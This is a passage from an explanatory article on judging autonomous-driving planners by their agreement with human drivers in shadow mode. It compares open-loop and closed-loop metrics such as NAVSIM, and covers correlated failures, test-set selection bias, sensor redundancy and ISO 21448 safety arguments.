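If the driver brakes acceptably and the system plans to brake within 0.5 m/s² of that, the plan is at most 0.5 m/s² outside the acceptable range. Agreement therefore limits how bad the planned braking can be, but only for a single moment on a road that the driver chose, and only if the driver was right.

### Four gaps between agreement and safety

Drivers and systems can make the same mistake. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same moment, so both miss the same cyclist. If each handles a share $p$ of situations poorly, and their failures have the correlation $\rho$, they both fail in a share

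$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and failures are independent, the driver and the system both fail in one situation in 10,000, so the driver does well in almost every situation that the system handles poorly. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail in about 0.6 per cent of situations, which means that the driver fails in about 60 per cent of the situations where the system does. If they fail in the same way, comparing them cannot flag any of these shared failures.

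Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of image-recognition networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. The networks performed simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters. A person's eyes and brain differ more from a network than two networks differ from each other, so the correlation between the driver's errors and the system's is probably lower. But training the system on recordings of human driving can raise it, because the system also learns the drivers' bad habits.

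Benchmark designers sometimes deliberately excuse errors that a planner shares with the human driver. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) waive the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also hide important failures.

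A system can also misperceive something and still act correctly, as with the unfamiliar stop sign described earlier. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test with many acceptable outcomes has limited relevance, because the system can pass by luck. For example, a system that failed to detect a green light would drive through it, as a careful driver would.

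In ordinary driving, a system can often do well by keeping its current speed and direction. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark based on real recordings, tested a planner that does only this and uses no cameras. The planner scored 79 per cent on a large driving dataset, compared with 91 per cent for human drivers. An engineer should therefore give agreement between the system and the driver much more weight in samples where the situation required the driver to change speed or direction.

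The system's own driving can create situations that no driver's recording contains. Besides the drift between the real and the virtual car, the system may also cope poorly once it has left the driver's path. Cao and colleagues tested this by generating camera images from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the driver's, and further forward or back along the road. One planner scored 61.0 on images generated from the driver's original positions but only 44.2 on images from the new ones. Its perception score hardly changed, from 37.6 to 36.9, so poor image quality probably does not explain the drop.

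Small, consistent errors can have the same effect over a longer drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds this barely matters, but over several minutes the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and fall further behind. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism and does not test it.

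The fourth gap concerns decisions that are better than the driver's. Suppose drivers act unacceptably in 1 per cent of samples. A perfect system would disagree with them in at least those samples. A developer who ranked systems by agreement would therefore place it below an exact copy of the drivers, which would never disagree with them.

### Does closeness to human driving predict closed-loop performance?

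Researchers can test this by scoring the same planners twice, first on recordings and then in a simulator where their decisions move the car. Codevilla and colleagues, who found the weak correlations described earlier, also examined how well scores on recordings identify the best of several versions, a choice developers often face. They made 12 comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. The network with the lowest average squared steering error was the best driver in 6 comparisons. The network whose steering error least often exceeded 10 per cent of the expert's steering angle was the best driver in 10.

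Codevilla and colleagues calculated their main correlations using only the half of the networks with better offline scores. Leaving out the worst performers usually lowers a correlation, so steering error may be more useful for telling a terrible network from a decent one than those correlations suggest.

According to Wang and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* showed that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. About 75 per cent of nuScenes scenes involve simply driving straight ahead, as *NAVSIM* points out, so a planner can stay close to the human path without detecting anything on the road.

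NAVSIM was a response to such results. A planner receives real sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves the car along this path on a simplified map, while other road users follow their recorded paths. Instead of measuring the distance from the driver, it computes

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

Here $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and $DAC$ is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ measures the time to collision, and $C$ measures comfort. All five lie between 0 and 1.

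The late-braking case shows the advantage. The system's distance from the driver's path is the same whether the pedestrian is 35 or 60 metres ahead. But at 35 metres the car hits her within the four seconds and scores zero, while at 60 metres it avoids the collision penalty.

| Study | Planners | Open-loop measure | Correlation with closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 networks | Average squared steering error | 0.39 (absolute value) |
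| Cao and colleagues | 83 | NAVSIM-style score, recorded positions only | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | The same, with shifted positions added | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the human path | −0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The original NAVSIM study compared 151 planners and found that its score correlated better with closed-loop results than a distance-based score did, for all five types of planner. Cao and colleagues then added a second stage. They score a planner's path from the recorded position, then score its new paths from generated positions four seconds later, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the first path ended. This roughly tests whether the planner can recover from its own deviations. The method takes about 13 planning steps per scene, compared with 80 in the full simulation.

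Some of this correlation arises because the NAVSIM score is a reworked version of the closed-loop score that both studies used for comparison, so the two penalise many of the same things. The planners in these correlation tests also received the true positions of all objects, so the results do not cover perception errors. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance in real vehicles.

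Wang and colleagues made a more independent comparison by matching published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a different simulator. The correlation was 0.90, but with only eight planners, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The result for distance from the human path is even less certain. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of values in its table give about −0.14. A negative correlation would be expected if smaller distances go with better driving, but seven planners are too few to establish or rule out a relationship.

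NAVSIM's progress subscore correlated with the closed-loop result at 0.83, and its collision subscore at only 0.45. This does not mean that progress matters more for safety, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate. The closed-loop score also rewards completing the route.

SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners but ranked fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the main score.

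People's ratings may capture some of what distance does not measure, but the Waymo rating study described earlier did not compare its ratings with closed-loop results.

### The case for open-loop scores

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, gives the best evidence in favour of open-loop scores. The researchers trained models of different sizes and let them drive among simulated road users, some of which could react. As they used more computing power for training, open-loop performance improved and closed-loop failures fell. Wang and colleagues give the relationship for failures as

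$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

where $\eta$ is the number of failures, $C$ is the computing power used for training, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain however much computing power was added. The Waymo researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They point out that earlier studies compared different kinds of models, whereas theirs belong to one family.

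This defence is relevant to shadow mode because a developer usually compares successive versions of one system. It is weaker if the new version has a different planner, since Wang and colleagues note that the relationship does not hold across architectures. Closeness to the drivers' behaviour and safety can also improve together because both depend on computing power, so the closer of two equally large models is not necessarily safer.

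Open-loop tests are also repeatable and use real sensor data. A planner that always gives the same output gets the same NAVSIM score every time, whereas Wang and colleagues report that scores for the same model varied by about 5 points between runs in their closed-loop simulator. Noise in the closed-loop results may therefore explain some of the cases where open-loop scores seem to fail to predict the closed-loop ranking. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

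All these studies score whole planners and not single flags, but they support using risk-based triggers alongside the distance between the two decisions.

### Why a set of flagged samples flatters the next version

Suppose the current version handles 100 of 100,000 samples poorly, and the developers find them all and turn them into a test set. The current version fails every test. A new version with the same overall failure rate, but whose failures are independent of the current version's, would pass almost all of them. Even with a correlation of 0.6 between the two versions' failures, the new version would pass about 40 of the 100. It would also fail about 40 samples that are missing from the test set because the current version handles them well.

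Developers can correct this by adding the new version's failures. The combined set then contains about 140 samples, and each version fails 100 of them. Developers need to find the new failures in the same way and with the same effort as the old ones.

NAVSIM shows how much the selection of scenes can change a score. To create a difficult benchmark, it removed the scenes that the planner without cameras handled well and those where the human driver scored badly. The planner's score fell from 79 to 22 per cent and the human score rose from 91 to 95 per cent, although neither drove differently. This filtering is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but neither new score describes ordinary driving.

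A version of the system that passes every flagged sample may still fail in a simpler situation that nobody flagged. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most sometimes failed easier tests after passing harder ones.

To estimate performance on the road, developers need to weight each group of situations by how common it is:

$$\hat f=\sum_g w_g f_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of driving that belongs to group $g$, and $f_g$ is the system's failure rate in that group. Suppose difficult situations make up 0.1 per cent of driving. If the system fails in 30 per cent of them and in 0.05 per cent of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 0.08 per cent. Without the weights, a test set with equal numbers of difficult and ordinary samples would give a failure rate of 15 per cent.

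Virginia Tech describes a test set built from about 300,000 randomly selected segments of human driving, covering some 31,000 miles. Researchers gave safety-critical segments a different weight from everyday ones, then reduced the selection to a small number of representative test cases.

The number of faults fixed is also a poor measure of progress. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. Developers should therefore estimate how often each flagged condition occurs before they count its repair as a gain in safety.

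### When the disagreement rate falls

A new version of the system may disagree with drivers less often because it imitates them more closely. The ActiveAD experiment described earlier showed that closer imitation need not reduce collisions much. If the system has learned from drivers to follow other cars too closely, some disagreements will disappear because it has become less safe.

The rate of disagreement may also fall because the recorded driving took place on easier roads. Suppose driver and system disagree 10 times per 100 kilometres in town and twice per 100 kilometres on motorways. If the motorway share of the recorded distance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall rate falls from 6 to 3.6, a drop of 40 per cent with no change in the software. Feng Guo of Virginia Tech warns of a similar bias in early performance data, because companies choose safe environments for their first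 deployments.

A higher threshold also lowers the flag rate, even if the system drives no better. Developers can rule out the effects of changes in roads and thresholds by replaying the same random recordings through the old and new versions of the system with the same threshold. Reviewers then judge the samples on which the two versions differ, without knowing which plan came from which version. Their review also shows whether the new version has merely copied the driver's mistakes.

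### Faults that other signals find

Developers have several other ways to detect failures, and each can find some faults that a comparison with the driver misses.

| Signal | Can find when the driver comparison cannot | Can miss when the driver comparison does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | An unfamiliar object that the car happens to pass safely | A wrong decision made with high confidence |
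| Redundant perception | A missed or false detection that does not change the plan | A bad plan based on correct detections, or an object that every sensor misses |
| Criticality measures | Danger that driver and system both accept, such as a very short gap | Danger from an object missing from the data |
| Closed-loop simulation | Danger that builds up through the system's own driving | A situation or reaction that nobody has modelled |

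Redundant perception uses several sensors or networks to detect the same objects independently. If their results differ, at least one is wrong. This check works even when the driver has no need to react. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing. Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

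In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. From these results, the researchers estimate failure probabilities of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

$$p=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

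or about one in 90,000. Testing the complete system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the failures of the second and third sensors had a correlation of 0.6, those two alone would fail together in about one encounter in 700. Failures of a camera and a radar should be less correlated than failures of two image networks. Gottschalk and colleagues found that using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. A driver's reaction can provide another check, especially when all the sensors miss the same object.

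Closed-loop simulation can measure how often the system's own decisions lead to crashes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. They also found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem. A recording of a human driving through the same roundabout would not show what happens to the traffic behind a car that stops there.

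To find crashes without simulating millions of uneventful miles, the researchers used importance sampling. They made dangerous behaviour by other road users more frequent in the test, then corrected for this when counting crashes. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an event in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each crash caused by that event counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash. For example, if a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in 10 in the test, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

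The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulation represents real traffic. A real driver's reaction can reveal a situation that the simulation omits, such as a lorry with loose ice on its roof. Developers can add that situation to the simulation and vary it to learn how dangerous it is. They can then look for an uncertainty or sensor signal that detects it when no driver is available for comparison.

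### The role of flags in a safety argument under ISO 21448

A safety argument sets out claims about the system, with evidence and assumptions for each. Werling and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as centred on repeated improvement, with field monitoring that continues to provide feedback after release. Flags fit this process well because they can reveal hazardous scenarios developers did not know about. The reviewed samples can also help identify triggering conditions and test whether a correction works.

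Zhao and colleagues distinguish debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers look for faults to correct and can concentrate on difficult cases. Acceptance testing measures the finished system's reliability, so the test cases have to follow the "operational profile", which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Finding flags is debug testing. A fleet in shadow mode records situations roughly as often as its drivers meet them, but selecting only the flagged samples changes those proportions, and the system's own driving would change them again.

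Flags can still contribute to a risk estimate if engineers combine them with other evidence. For one triggering condition, the collision rate is

$$\lambda=E\times P(F\mid T)\times P(C\mid F,T)$$

where $E$ is how often the condition occurs per kilometre, $P(F\mid T)$ is the probability that the system fails when the condition $T$ occurs, and $P(C\mid F,T)$ is the probability that this failure leads to a collision. Take the earlier example of a detector that is late for 12 of 200 pedestrians behind parked cars, and suppose that those 200 come from an unselected 100,000 kilometres of recordings. If simulation indicates that one late detection in 100 leads to a collision, this condition alone would cause 1.2 collisions per million kilometres. The average human rate that Liu and colleagues use is about 1.9 per million kilometres for all crashes, so this one weakness would be serious. The flag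 would have drawn attention to it, but the estimate also needs the unselected recordings and the simulation.

Developers can also use a lack of new flags to limit the rate of unknown hazardous scenarios. If the software detects a share $r$ of them and finds no new one in $N$ kilometres, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}<\frac{3}{rN}$$

With 60 per cent recall and 1 million kilometres, the limit is 5 per million kilometres. This limit assumes that the roads and software have not changed, and that the recall measured on known faults also applies to unknown ones. The second assumption is hard to defend, because recall may be zero for faults that the driver and the system share.

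Demonstrating safety directly requires far more driving, with the system in control. Gottschalk and colleagues take as their baseline that average drivers in Germany cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. Even if the system caused no deaths, a developer would need about 750 million kilometres to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. Kilometres in shadow mode cannot count towards this total, because the human driver's actions determined the outcome.

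Combining these kinds of evidence remains difficult under ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues write that, for systems that allow the driver to look away, the standard suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts but is vague about how. A developer therefore has to state how each confirmed flag changes the risk estimate, and which assumptions about recall, exposure and driver quality support that change.

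After release, there may be no driver whose reactions the software can compare with the system's. The developer can still test new versions in shadow mode in cars that people drive, or run them alongside the approved version. Field monitoring of the approved system has to use other signals, such as near-collisions, sudden braking and disagreements between sensors.
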